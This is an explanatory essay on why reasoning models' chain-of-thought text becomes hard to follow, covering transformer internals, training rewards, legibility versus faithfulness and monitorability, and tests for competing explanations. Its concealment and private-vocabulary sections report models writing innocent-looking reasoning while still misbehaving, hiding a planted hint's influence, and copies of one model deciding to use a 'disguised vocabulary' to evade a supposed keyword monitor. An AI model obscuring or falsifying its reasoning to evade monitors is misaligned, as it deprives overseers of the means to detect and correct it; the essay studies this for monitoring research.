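# Hard-to-follow language-model text: a gap between internal states and words, or poor writing?

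## How a language model's internal states become words

A language model is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time, each time calculating which piece is likely to come next. Many recent systems are "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer. People often struggle to follow that working, and sometimes the answer as well. The text may be full of jargon and missing words, or close to gibberish. When OpenAI reported on a case of misbehaving AI agents, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, presume it did so because readers would have found the originals illegible.

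A language model's text might be hard to follow because the model works with internal concepts that ordinary language expresses poorly, because nobody trained it to write for a reader, or because the odd words are a by-product with no function. Choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of what happens inside a model between one word and the next.

### One token's path through the model

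Nearly all leading language models use a design called the transformer. A transformer first cuts text, such as "The capital of France is", into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in a table with one row for every entry in the vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts the length of these vectors at hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

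The vector for "is" then passes through a stack of layers (OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96). Each layer calculates an adjustment and adds it to the vector. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the "residual stream". After each layer, it equals the original token vector plus all the adjustments so far. Each adjustment stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The model's internal states, or activations, are the values of this stream, with one vector for each token at each layer.

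A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from elsewhere in the text. It gives a weight to the current position and to every earlier one, and adds a weighted mix of what it finds there. The feed-forward part works on the current position alone. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the state $x_i^l$ of token $i$ after layer $l$ is

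$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1},\ldots,x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^l = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

In the example, the vector at "is" starts out representing little more than a common verb. Attention can add information from "capital" and "France", and the feed-forward layers can add what the model learned about that pair in training. By the last layer, the vector has more to do with what should come next than with the word "is".

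A final table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, turns the top vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the vocabulary held only "Paris", "the" and "Lyon", with scores of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities would be 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again to get the next one.

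That draw discards a great deal of information. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 10,000 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 160,000 bits. Much of the vector's capacity may hold nothing useful, so these figures may overstate the loss, but the difference in scale is real. Elhage and colleagues note that the tables for turning tokens into vectors and back mostly use a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to store other things.

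### How earlier work reaches later words

In the route a human reader can see, the model writes "Paris" and the word then goes back in at the first layer like any other token, so every layer can work on it.

The model also keeps using the internal states behind earlier words. In a standard transformer, attention at each layer reads the states that the layer below produced at the current position and all earlier ones (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). So while the model works on the next word, it can draw on the token "Paris" and also on the vectors it computed at "France" and "is". A terse or peculiar word could therefore, at least in principle, accompany a rich internal state that later layers can use but that readers can't see, because they have only the words.

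Attention carries information forward in the text and from lower layers to higher ones, never back down. Later tokens can use a result that first appears at layer 60 from layer 61 onwards, but not at layer 5. This limits calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before, such as playing out a chess game move by move. Each step has to happen in a higher layer than the last, so a long enough calculation runs out of layers. To continue, the model has to put an intermediate result into a token, which re-enters at the bottom layer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in a transformer, any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must pass through the written text at some point, with the text acting as working memory.

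A transformer can do a lot of work in parallel, such as checking every word of a document for a misspelling, but it can do only a limited number of serial steps, where each step depends on the one before. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as the longest run of dependent operations that fits between two interpretable points, such as two written tokens. For a model with $L$ layers, vectors of $D$ numbers and a text of $T$ tokens, that length grows no faster than $L(\log T + \log D)$. This bound rises in proportion to the number of layers, but doubling the text adds only a fixed amount per layer.

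This description applies to the standard design. Some experimental architectures pass internal states back to the bottom layer without producing any text. According to press reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a looped design, but OpenAI had not categorically confirmed this when Davies and Bearman wrote.

It also doesn't follow from the argument that people can read what passes through the text. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in theory use tokens with meanings entirely different from the usual ones. They don't expect this, because models first learn language by predicting human writing and so tend to use words roughly as people do. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts a token as an interpretable point if the model learned its meaning from material that humans can understand, even if later training makes the reasoning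 illegible in practice. By this measure, a model can have a modest capacity for unwritten serial work and still write text that nobody can follow.

### Concepts as directions

If internal states are lists of numbers, it is not obvious where a concept could be in them. The usual answer is that a concept corresponds to a direction. Think of each vector as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In some early language models, the step from the point for "king" to the point for "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman":

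$$\text{queen} \approx \text{king} + v_{\text{male}\to\text{female}}.$$

The vector $v$ is then a direction for gender. Moving along it changes that one attribute and leaves the rest of the meaning mostly unchanged. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the idea that concepts are directions from this example to current models and find it too simple as a general law. Some concepts form other patterns, so "direction or pattern" is a safer phrase than "direction" alone. The days of the week, for instance, can lie on a circle, which fits their repeating order.

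One internal state can combine many such concepts. The AI company Anthropic calls the recurring patterns "features" and says that internal states combine them the way words combine letters. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the vector for a mention of the Matterhorn, which may lie far along directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramids and peaks at once.

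English has words for all of those, but nothing in the mechanism requires it. Training keeps whatever directions help the model predict text or solve problems, and a useful direction might correspond to no single word, or to a distinction that would take a paragraph to explain. How often that happens, and whether it is related to the hard-to-follow text, are empirical questions. Even when no single word fits, a model can explain an unfamiliar idea in several sentences, as people often do.

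### Reasoning text, final answers and what training rewards

A reasoning model first writes reasoning text, or a chain of thought, to use in its own calculation, and then writes a final answer for the user. The same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) produce both, one token at a time, as described above.

The reasoning text a person sees on the screen may not be what the model wrote. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish the raw reasoning text from the processed version that a provider may release in its place, and warn that a summary can remove hedging and backtracking or add coherence that the original lacked. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), based on vendors' documentation from May 2026, Anthropic's interface could return reasoning in full, in summary or not at all, depending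 on the model and settings, while OpenAI returned only summaries. Anyone judging a hard-to-follow text needs to know which version they have, because a smooth summary is not evidence that the raw reasoning was smooth.

The two kinds of text also have different training histories. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of mostly human writing. Reasoning models then go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces to two 2024 papers, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. In the method as *ReSyn* (2026) describes it, the model receives a question and generates several candidate solutions, and a program scores each one 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Training then adjusts the weights to make solutions like the successful ones more likely. The program might compare the final number with a known result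 for a math problem, or run the code against tests for a programming task.

Call the reasoning text $z$, the model's answer $y$ and the correct answer $y^*$. The reward in *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) is

$$r(y^*, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ matches } y^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The reward formula does not include the reasoning text $z$, so a clear derivation and a page of fragments get the same reward if both end in the right number.

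This training also shapes the reasoning text. When a solution succeeds, the update makes the whole sequence more likely, including the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues liken reasoning text in this phase to activations, because nobody grades it directly but training shapes it through its contribution to the result. Training favours reasoning that helps the model reach correct answers. The text stays clear if clarity helps with that, or if nothing pushes against it. Training can also reinforce quirks that happened to be present in successful attempts.

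Real training also departs from the formula. Developers sometimes add a reward for following a set format, or a penalty for length, which acts on the reasoning text directly. Even a plain answer check puts a little pressure on formatting because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a program may reject a correct solution whose answer has an unexpected format. Developers may also train final answers to score well with human raters or a model of their preferences. Korbak and colleagues expect some of that pressure to affect the reasoning, since the same weights produce both.

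### Legibility, coverage, faithfulness and monitorability

People who call a model's reasoning "opaque" may be making one of several complaints, and evidence for one complaint is often weak evidence for another.

Legibility is how easily a given reader can follow a text. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) assume a reader with the same language abilities as the user who asked the question. By their definition, confused or mistaken reasoning can still be fully legible if a person can follow it.

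Coverage is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer appears in the text. Emmons and colleagues assess it by asking whether a reader with the user's expertise could get from the text to the answer without supplying any non-trivial step. They score coverage separately from legibility, so a text in a language the user cannot read may still have full coverage if a translation would reveal every step.

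A model's stated reasoning is faithful to the extent that it accurately reports the internal computation that produced the answer, so faithfulness cannot be judged from the text alone. Li and colleagues count a reasoning step as faithful only if the model's internal states encode its content and that encoding contributes causally to the output. Faithfulness should not require a complete report. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, observe that stating every influence would amount to transcribing the entire computation, and ask only that the text name the key factors.

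Two invented examples show how legibility and faithfulness come apart. In the first, the question is which of four South American cities lies highest, and someone has slipped a note into the prompt saying that the answer is C. The model writes:

> Bogotá lies in the Andes at about 2,600 metres.
> The other cities on the list are lower, so the answer is C.

This is easy to follow and contains everything a reader needs to reach the answer. But if the note alone determined the choice, and the model would have picked Lima without it, then the text is legible and has full coverage but is unfaithful. Anthropic gives a similar example of a student who receives a note with the answer before an exam, then writes a justification that never mentions the note.

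In the second example the question is whether 23 × 14 is divisible by 7. The model writes:

> Marrow 23 lantern, 230 92 tilt 322.
> Sevens 322 hush, overshade yes.

Suppose that inside the model "marrow … lantern" corresponds to splitting 14 into 10 and 4 and multiplying each by 23, "tilt" to adding the two products, "hush" to a remainder of zero, and "overshade" to drawing the conclusion. Suppose also that the model carried out those steps and that they produced the answer. The text is then faithful and has good coverage, but hardly anyone could understand it without knowing what the words correspond to.

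Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning text. Bürger and colleagues use a definition from Guan and colleagues, "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". The monitor may be a person or another model, and the result depends on both the monitor and the property it is checking. A monitor checking whether the note influenced the answer about Bogotá would learn nothing from the reasoning text, but one that knew what "marrow" and "tilt" meant could check the multiplication line by line. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail: the text may omit the relevant information, it may present the information in a form that people or other models cannot easily understand, or the monitor may be wrong even when the text is clear. Clearer writing directly addresses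 only the second.

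## Competing explanations of hard-to-follow text, and what each predicts

Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and found that long reasoning became illegible in a few kinds of task. Belshaw's *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* reprints an example from Anthropic's report, in which the model seems to be planning moves in a game of solitaire. It joins nearly all its words with hyphens, scatters arrows and skulls among the cards, and uses labels such as "9♥-window". OpenAI's o3 model has produced a different kind of odd text, such as "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, the blogger 1a3orn (2025) finds it hard to see how text like that could help the model reason.

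A patient reader can work out a plan from the card-game text. The "9♥-window" appears to be the run of moves during which the nine of hearts occupies one of the game's few spare spaces. The line from o3 has no similar clue to its meaning. A single explanation may not fit both texts, and there are at least five candidates.

### Concepts that words fit badly

If there is a representation gap, the model has computed something useful that English has no good equivalent for, so it produces the nearest available tokens, which read as jargon or nonsense. Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* compares this kind of pressure on language to discussing quantum physics with the vocabulary of an eight-year-old.

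*What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) calls putting abstract reasoning into discrete symbols a "lossy compression" of the underlying thought. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) goes further and calls many internal states "untranslatable" if the vocabulary lacks the digits, variable names or operations that a calculation needs. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a collection of arguments for and against AI that reasons without words, paraphrases an argument from plausibility by the researcher Eric Drexler that it would be strange if the best language for a machine that can use rich vectors consisted of symbols for "mouth noises".

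The numerical case compares how much a token can carry with how much an internal state can. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a forecast told as a story, use it to explain why developers might want models to pass vectors to themselves instead of words. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a vector of 8,192 sixteen-bit numbers, the ratio in bits is

$$\frac{8{,}192 \times 16}{\log_2 100{,}000} \approx \frac{131{,}072}{16.6} \approx 7{,}900.$$

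The result depends mainly on the size of the vector. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) gives about 2,700 for vectors of 2,560 numbers. The token's 16.6 bits are a maximum, and tokens in ordinary prose rarely carry close to that much because much of it is predictable. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 87 per cent, writing "Paris" conveys about 0.2 bits to a reader with the same expectations.

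Kokotajlo and colleagues call reasoning in vectors "neuralese". Others use the word for an alien language made of written tokens, and *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* tries to clear up the confusion. The difference matters here because a model that reasons in vectors leaves no text to interpret. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes Coconut, an experimental model that reasons this way.

The looped design the press attributed to OpenAI's Astra is a smaller change. Sebastian Raschka points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, and does not by itself suppress written reasoning. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, said the model's hidden serial depth was not substantially larger than GPT-4's.

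### What the bandwidth figures leave out

The ratio of nearly 8,000 compares storage space, and a model may be able to use only a small part of that space. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives the capacity of a vector as

$$C = d_{\text{eff}} \log_2 B,$$

where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of coordinates that do useful work and $B$ is the number of values that a reader can tell apart on each one. Suppose that only 500 of the 8,192 coordinates vary independently and that later layers can distinguish four values on each. The vector then carries 1,000 bits, or 60 times as much as a token. Those numbers are invented, but they show how far the ratio can fall without any change in the size of the vector.

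Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tried to fit as much text as possible into one vector. They froze a language model, placed an adjustable vector in front of a text, and tuned the vector until the model could reproduce the text from it. In a small Llama model, a vector of 2,048 numbers had a theoretical capacity of 32,768 bits. The tuned vectors supplied about 2,120 bits, or 6 per cent of that. It would still take at least 125 tokens to carry that much, so the gap in capacity between vectors and tokens is real, but much smaller than the storage figures suggest.

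Even that may overstate what a model can use. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov and colleagues (2026) made vectors from which models could reproduce a passage perfectly, then added them to prompts for other tasks. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell, even with the original passage still in the prompt. When the models had to generate their answers, performance collapsed almost completely. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that such a vector can make a model recite a passage without giving it information it can use flexibly. However, both teams built their vectors by optimisation, and neither measured how much unspoken content a model's internal state holds during ordinary work.

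The bandwidth argument also wrongly assumes that only the written token survives from one step to the next. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* makes this mistake outright when it describes everything except the token as "deleted" before the next pass. Later tokens can also attend to earlier internal states, as Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge in the same passage as their calculation. The model therefore only has to put into its next word the results from high layers that lower layers will need.

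A limit on how much information each token can carry doesn't make anything inexpressible either. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow $10^{50}$ different sequences, and a model can write thousands of tokens. If the vocabulary has no token for a symbol, the model can usually spell it out or define a substitute. But the limit makes full expression slow, and meeting a reader's needs makes it slower. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) calculates that the task record an AI agent needed to keep, 110 to 281 bits, would fit in 7 to 17 tokens if packed perfectly. Written with one line per item, the record took about twenty tokens per item.

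*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* gives a reason to expect the gap to stay narrow. To be useful, a model has to produce essays, emails and code. If its internal concepts were far from human ones, it would need extra work to translate them into everything it wrote. If they were close, it would gain less by reasoning outside language. A gap could still exist in areas where human concepts work poorly, and nobody knows in advance how large those areas are.

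The bandwidth figures are a good reason for a model to abbreviate, but weak evidence that it has thoughts words can't convey.

### No word, too many words, or words left out

"There is no word for it" can mean simply that the language lacks a word for a concept. This is common and usually harmless. English had no word for a "9♥-window", but one sentence was enough to explain it. The phrase can also mean that even a paragraph or several pages would fail to convey the concept well enough for someone to use it, which is what a representation gap in the strong sense requires. Researchers have tried to coin words for machine concepts, which makes sense only if a concept can be stable and useful before it has a name.

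In other cases the model could write the full description, but it would take too long. A model that refers to the nine of hearts forty times will save a lot of tokens by using a label, just as a chess player writes "Nf3" instead of describing the move.

Another possibility is that clear words for the idea exist and would have added little length, but the model didn't use them. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) gives an example of AI writing about code: "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original". Programmers call a failing test "red", so the sentence probably means that the new tests fail on the old code, as they should if they detect the bug. "The new tests all fail on the old code" is about as short and much easier to follow.

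### Shorthand

The shorthand explanation attributes hard-to-follow text to training that rewards correct answers, whatever their wording, and often penalises length. Such training doesn't penalise a model for dropping predictable words or giving common words private meanings, and may reward it for doing so. 1a3orn suggests that the shorthand could start with a familiar word used in a slightly unusual sense. In o3's reasoning, for instance, "watchers" seems to refer to people who might be reading it. More words could shift in the same way until outsiders can't follow the text.

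Clark and colleagues draw on the study of human language to argue for compression as the explanation. People speak to listeners with limited memory, and wording that listeners repeatedly fail to understand tends to die out. Training on math and code involves no such listener, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so training can favor dense wording over clear wording. Clark and colleagues test this with a psycholinguistic comparison of AI and human prose and a small training experiment. Belshaw also leans towards compression as the explanation of the card-game text, but admits that this is a guess.

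Shorthand can be very hard to follow even when it expresses ordinary ideas. Andresen gives an example from Llanito, a blend of Spanish and English spoken around Gibraltar: "Llévate el brolly que it's raining cats and dogs". Llanito speakers use whichever language has the word or phrase that fits best. Someone who knows only one of the languages can't follow the sentence, though it just means "take the umbrella, it's pouring".

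If a strange vocabulary helps a model reason, removing it should greatly reduce the model's accuracy. 1a3orn adds that the vocabulary's word frequencies should follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, as in human languages, where a few words are very common and most are rare. The vocabulary should also save tokens. This is easy to check but hard to judge by eye, because an abbreviation can take more tokens than the full word if the tokenizer has a single token for the word and none for the abbreviation.

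A model's language can also drift without improving its performance. If drift were the only cause of odd language, 1a3orn argues, penalising that language during training would not hurt performance. DeepSeek reported a slight loss of performance when it rewarded its R1 model for keeping its reasoning in one language, according to a passage that a commenter quotes under 1a3orn's post. This is only weak evidence against pure drift, because almost any extra training goal can reduce performance on the main one.

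### Writing without a reader in mind

A writer who fails to model the reader leaves out context the reader needs. The writer knows what a label refers to, which file "the original" is and why a step follows, and doesn't notice that the reader lacks this knowledge. People do this constantly. Clark and colleagues cite a 2022 study of contracts and other legal texts by Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, whose title gives the finding, "Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language". Lawyers, too, might have said that their texts were hard to follow because the ideas were too technical for plain English.

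A model writing reasoning text may have no reader to keep in mind. Andresen calls this text scratch paper that happens to be in English because the training data was in English. Human languages change too, and King Alfred's English of 891 is unreadable today without study. But each generation had to understand its parents, which slowed the change and forced speakers to repair losses that made speech unclear. When Old English lost the word endings that marked who did what to whom, speakers came to rely on a fixed word order instead. Reasoning text doesn't need such repairs if the model that wrote it can still use it.

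A final answer has a reader, so the failure there is a misjudgement of what that reader knows. After hours of work on a problem, a model may use labels it coined along the way that the user has never seen. Experts and novices should then struggle to different degrees, and a request such as "write this for someone who hasn't seen the earlier work" should help a lot.

According to Anthropic's report, the model typically returned to a more normal style shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person. So it could write plainly when something outside its own reasoning had to read the text. This fits both the shorthand and missing-reader explanations. It is weaker evidence against a representation gap than it seems, because the plain message might contain only the conclusion and leave out the parts that were hard to put into words.

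### By-products

1a3orn argues that training can preserve text that does nothing, just as athletes who win in red socks may go on wearing them. If a model happens to repeat a word after a good piece of reasoning and then succeeds, training reinforces both the reasoning and the repetition. After many rounds, the repetition may appear whenever the good reasoning does. 1a3orn calls such text a "spandrel", biologists' term for a feature that evolved as a side effect of something else.

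A text can also be useful without meaning anything. In one transcript that 1a3orn quotes, the model repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes that it is going insane, and then resumes the task. The nonsense may help the model move away from an approach that wasn't working, much as a walk can help a person. If so, it should come in large chunks and be rarer in models that can break up their reasoning by using tools, and removing it should hurt performance somewhat. Strange language may also arise because two learned habits interfere with each other. It would then be more common on unusual questions, especially ones that combine topics the model normally encounters separately.

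Some gibberish comes from how a model is hosted rather than from what it learned. The hosting company may use unsuitable sampling settings, a damaged or over-compressed copy of the weights, or the wrong prompt format. Anyone with access to the same model on another service can check by sending the same prompt to both several times. If only one service returns gibberish, its setup can explain the problem without assuming that the model has concepts it can't put into words.

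Whether o3's strange words fall into any of these categories is in dispute, and the tests come later.

### Concealment

A model might write obscurely because it expects someone to read its reasoning and has something to hide. Concealment can also arise without intent. Andresen argues that developers correct only the problems they see, so over time they may select for models whose problems never show in the reasoning. This can happen even if developers never penalize the reasoning directly, since changing the training data in response to something they read there has a similar effect.

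Deliberate concealment is the explanation with the most serious consequences, but hard-to-follow text is poor evidence for it, because ordinary-looking text is more likely to get past a monitor. A 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, which Andresen cites, supports this. When the researchers penalised bad intentions in the model's reasoning, the model learned to write innocent-sounding reasoning and continued to misbehave.

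1a3orn doubts that deliberate obfuscation explains o3's vocabulary. If it did, the strange words should be more common when there is more reason to expect scrutiny. When o3 answered science questions, it used "marinade" about 8,300 times as often as the word appears in ordinary human text. In tests of its alignment, where people were more likely to be checking, it used the word about 6,900 times as often. One word can't settle the matter, but this difference is the opposite of what deliberate obfuscation predicts.

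### What each explanation predicts

For each explanation, the table shows the result to expect if that explanation alone accounted for a text's difficulty. "Readability training" means further training that rewards a model for writing text people can follow.

| Explanation | Does a plain rewrite keep the content? | Does readability training cost accuracy? | Does deleting the odd text hurt? | Does difficulty vary with the intended reader? | Do the internal states translate into plain words? |
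|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation gap | No, or only at extreme length | Yes, even with unlimited length | Yes, a lot | Little | No, or only vaguely |
| Shorthand | Yes, in more words | Yes if length is limited, otherwise little | Yes, a lot | Somewhat, with longer text for outsiders | Yes |
| Failure to model the reader | Yes, once someone adds the missing context | Little or none | Yes, where the text contains needed steps | Yes, strongly | Yes |
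| By-product | There is little content to keep | Little or none | Little, or somewhat if the text works as a pause | Little; it varies with training or hosting | Yes, but the content has little to do with the odd words |
| Concealment | Only if the rewriter knows the hidden meaning | Possibly, and clearer text may be no more honest | Yes, if the hidden reasoning is in the text | Yes, harder when the model expects a monitor | Yes, including content that the text leaves out |

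A successful rewrite is strong evidence against a representation gap. If someone turns the passage into ordinary English and the model can continue from that version as well as from the original, then English could express what the model needed. The rewriter must not solve the problem independently and add a new argument, which is a real risk when the rewriter is a capable model. A failed rewrite is weaker evidence because the passage may contain ideas that are hard to express in English, but it may also contain no ideas, or the rewriter may not have been skilled enough.

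The best test of whether text is a by-product is to delete it and see whether accuracy drops. But the researcher Jozdien points out in the comments on 1a3orn's post that a model that normally writes certain tokens is in an unfamiliar situation without them, so accuracy may drop even if they carried no information. A small drop could come from this unfamiliarity, or it could mean that the text worked as a pause or contained a minor step. A large drop is harder to explain if the text was purely a by-product, especially if filler of the same length doesn't restore accuracy.

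Rewriting the text gives the same result whether the model used shorthand or failed to model the reader, so telling these explanations apart takes a different experiment. One option is to allow the model a longer answer without mentioning a reader, and then to name a reader while keeping the original length limit. The longer answer should be easier to follow if length was the obstacle, while naming a reader should help more if the model left out context because it wasn't writing for anyone in particular.

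If readability training lowers a model's accuracy, that alone does little to distinguish the explanations, because a representation gap, shorthand and some forms of concealment all predict it. Letting the model write as much as it likes helps tell the first two apart, since the loss should then shrink towards nothing if shorthand caused it but persist if a representation gap did. If a tool translates the internal states behind an opaque passage into plain words, and those words correctly predict what the model does next, a representation gap becomes unlikely for that passage. A vague translation is harder to interpret, because the tool may be at fault. Content that appears in the states but not in the text is consistent with concealment, but also with text ordinarily leaving some things out.

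A hard-to-follow text may have more than one cause. 1a3orn imagines a strange phrase that begins as an accident, survives because it breaks up repetitive reasoning, and later takes on a meaning that the model uses. The card-game transcript also seems to have mixed causes. "9♥-window" is shorthand, the column labels need context that an outsider doesn't have, and the rows of skulls may do nothing. Deleting the whole passage would probably ruin the plan, but it wouldn't show whether the skulls do anything, so each kind of oddity needs its own test.

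## Describing and scoring how hard a text is to follow

Calling a text "illegible" does little to identify the cause, because texts can be hard to follow in different ways. Published examples show at least five: dense but grammatical prose, private vocabulary, mixed languages or scripts, broken syntax, and repetition. One text can have several of these problems, and they point to different explanations.

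### Dense prose and private vocabulary

Dense prose is grammatical but uses more technical terms and leaves out more steps than its reader can comfortably handle. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is the safety report released in June with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are one underlying model with different safeguards. It describes the model's reasoning text as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon and more telegraphic phrasing, which omits small words. Almost completely illegible passages were rare.

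People who tried the model before release, inside and outside Anthropic, complained of "dense, difficult-to-follow writing in places" and said it volunteered less explanation of its ongoing work. These people were the model's readers, so their complaints fit a failure to model the reader. But the comments were informal, and Anthropic says that none of the pilot feedback was entirely new and that some of it disagreed with the company's own measurements. Measures based on grammar, like those Clark and colleagues use, are a firmer way to compare one model's prose with another's.

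Mythos 5's denser reasoning doesn't seem to have helped it hide anything. On tests such as SHADE-Arena, which measure whether a model can pursue a hidden goal unnoticed, it was generally worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, at hiding its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning.

Private vocabulary is a different problem, because the reader knows the words but not what they mean in that text. The best-known case is OpenAI's o3, which uses "vantage", "overshadow", "disclaim" and "marinade" in this way. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI documented this style in a 2025 study of training models not to scheme. The words are thousands of times more common in o3's text than in ordinary English, but their frequency can't show whether they mean anything.

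Working out what an odd word means to a model requires reading it in context many times. Apollo's Bronson Schoen, who has done this, estimates that the odd words are close to their English sense about a third of the time and too vague to pin down otherwise. The estimate is an impression, not a count, and comes second-hand from Techno 之王 (2026), *人类，越来越难理解AI*, a Chinese-language article about a podcast interview. The examples are more useful than the fraction. "Craft" looks like shorthand, because it seems to consistently mark the move from private reasoning to the reply, as in "let's craft message to final". "Disclaimer illusions", from the same odd vocabulary, looks more like a by-product, because it appears in the middle of a math problem with no connection to the text around it.

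A model can also adopt a private vocabulary deliberately, to get past a monitor. Anthropic describes an incident in which several copies of Mythos 5 were working on math problems, accidentally ended up in the same workspace, and kept shutting down each other's processes. Some wrongly concluded that a keyword filter was reading their reasoning and killing the processes, so they decided to switch to a "disguised vocabulary". The name they gave this tactic made it easy to spot. Anthropic observed only one such conflict, which is too few to estimate how often this happens.

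### Mixed scripts, broken syntax and repetition

Language mixing is easier to count. In February 2026 OpenAI published Apollo's finding that 0.55 per cent of the tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning were in a non-Latin script. The rate was 0.016 per cent for GPT-5 and 0.012 per cent for a version of GPT-5.2, so it fell slightly before rising more than fortyfold. These figures don't show a steady rise that could simply be extrapolated to later models.

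The foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, so a reader with a dictionary could follow them. These substitutions count against a representation gap, because an English word would have fitted in the same place. But Apollo also found more foreign words where the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops, and those look more like a by-product of the degradation. A single rate counts both kinds together. It also misses foreign words written in Latin letters, such as the German "verdammt" ("damn") in Anthropic's card-puzzle transcript.

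Broken syntax leaves out or runs together the parts of a sentence that show how the words relate. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Capable yet Parsimonious*, compared reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with reasoning from other models on the same problems. The texts are stand-ins for the models' native reasoning, which the vendors withhold, although on open models such stand-ins resembled the native text in wording and structure. One problem included the equations

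$$a^2+ab+b^2=3(a+b), \qquad a^2+ac+c^2=3(a+c).$$

Astra dealt with them in one line:

> Subtract first two gives (b-c)(a+b+c-3)=0 so sum3.

"Sum3" means that $a+b+c=3$. That follows only if $b$ and $c$ are different. Astra's line omits this condition, while the other two models in the comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, both stated it. The line therefore has a legibility fault ("sum3") and a small coverage gap (the missing condition). A few more words would fix both, as expected of shorthand. Luo and colleagues compare the style to mental arithmetic, where a practised person doesn't write down every step.

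Anthropic's card-puzzle transcript is a much more severe case. Near the end of training, the model began these puzzles in understandable language, but in most episodes with long reasoning its text gradually became incomprehensible. No other training task produced such extreme text or produced it so often, and Anthropic labels the printed excerpt an extreme example. Near-illegible text was rare overall but common in one kind of long task, so anyone who quotes a rate needs to say which task it comes from. Because the model had started out writing plainly about the same cards, ordinary words were available for at least the basic moves. These findings describe an older model; Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in September.

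Repetition can make a text hard to follow even if every sentence is clear, because the reader loses track of what is new. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) measures repetition by turning each sentence into a vector and comparing it with every earlier sentence. It counts a sentence as redundant if the closest match scores above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point the same way. On logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, 48 per cent of the sentences from the small model Qwen3-4B were redundant, compared with 13 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

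Luo and colleagues used a cruder check, an ordinary file compressor, which shrinks repetitive text more than varied text. Astra's reasoning shrank the least on all three of their benchmarks. That rules out heavy repetition but doesn't show that the reasoning is clear, since a page of random letters is also hard to compress.

### Asking a model to score the text

To assess whether a whole text makes sense, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to score texts. Counts of foreign words or repeated sentences don't measure this. Emmons and colleagues published a full set of instructions for scoring legibility and coverage separately.

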